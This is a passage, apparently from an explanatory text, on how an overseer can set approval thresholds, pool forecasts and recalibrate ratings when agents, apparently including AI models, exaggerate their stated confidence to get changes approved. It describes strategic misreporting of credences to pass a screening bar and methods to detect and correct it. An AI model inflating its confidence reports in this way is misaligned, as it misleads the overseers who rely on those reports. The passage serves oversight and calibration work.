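An overseer who only screens can do without readable numbers if he sets the bar in the right place, and he can use the reports he refuses to find that place. In the software example, agents exaggerate only if this gets them over the bar, so the highest refused report shows the lowest credence that now gets through. If the bar is at 70% and he sees refused reports of up to 50%, he is refusing changes with credences between 40% and 50% that he would want to approve. Lowering the bar to 60% brings the highest refused report down to 40%, his break-even point, and he doesn't have to know what approval is worth to the agents. This method fails if some agents always report honestly, because their refused reports can fall anywhere below the bar. He would then have to approve a random sample of the changes he would otherwise refuse and see how many work.

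Someone who combines forecasts needs to know what the numbers mean, since averaging doesn't remove an exaggeration that everyone shares. Separating the roles is the best fix here, but combining forecasts can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate. An agent with the larger prize adds 4.5 points if approval is proportional to its report alone, but only 0.45 points if approval is proportional to the average of ten agents' reports, because each agent then has a tenth of the influence. This reduction depends on the agents not coordinating.

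To compare raters, a reader should give them the same cases under the same payoff. Where the cases have outcomes, Brier scores show who is more accurate, and recalibrating each rater separately shows how much of the difference comes from how they use the scale. Where there are no outcomes and no stakes, vignettes are the substitute. If two people rated themselves for different employers, no correction will show how much of the difference between their numbers comes from the employers.

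Recalibration is most reliable for tracking one rater over time, as long as the payoff, the tasks and the wording stay the same. A developer can ask a fixed set of questions each month, in the same words and with nothing at stake, and compare the ratings with how often the answers are correct. If the ratings rise and the success rate doesn't, the meaning of the numbers has changed. When the developer retrains the model, the old correction no longer applies, and estimating the success rate for even one reported number to within five percentage points takes another 740 cases.
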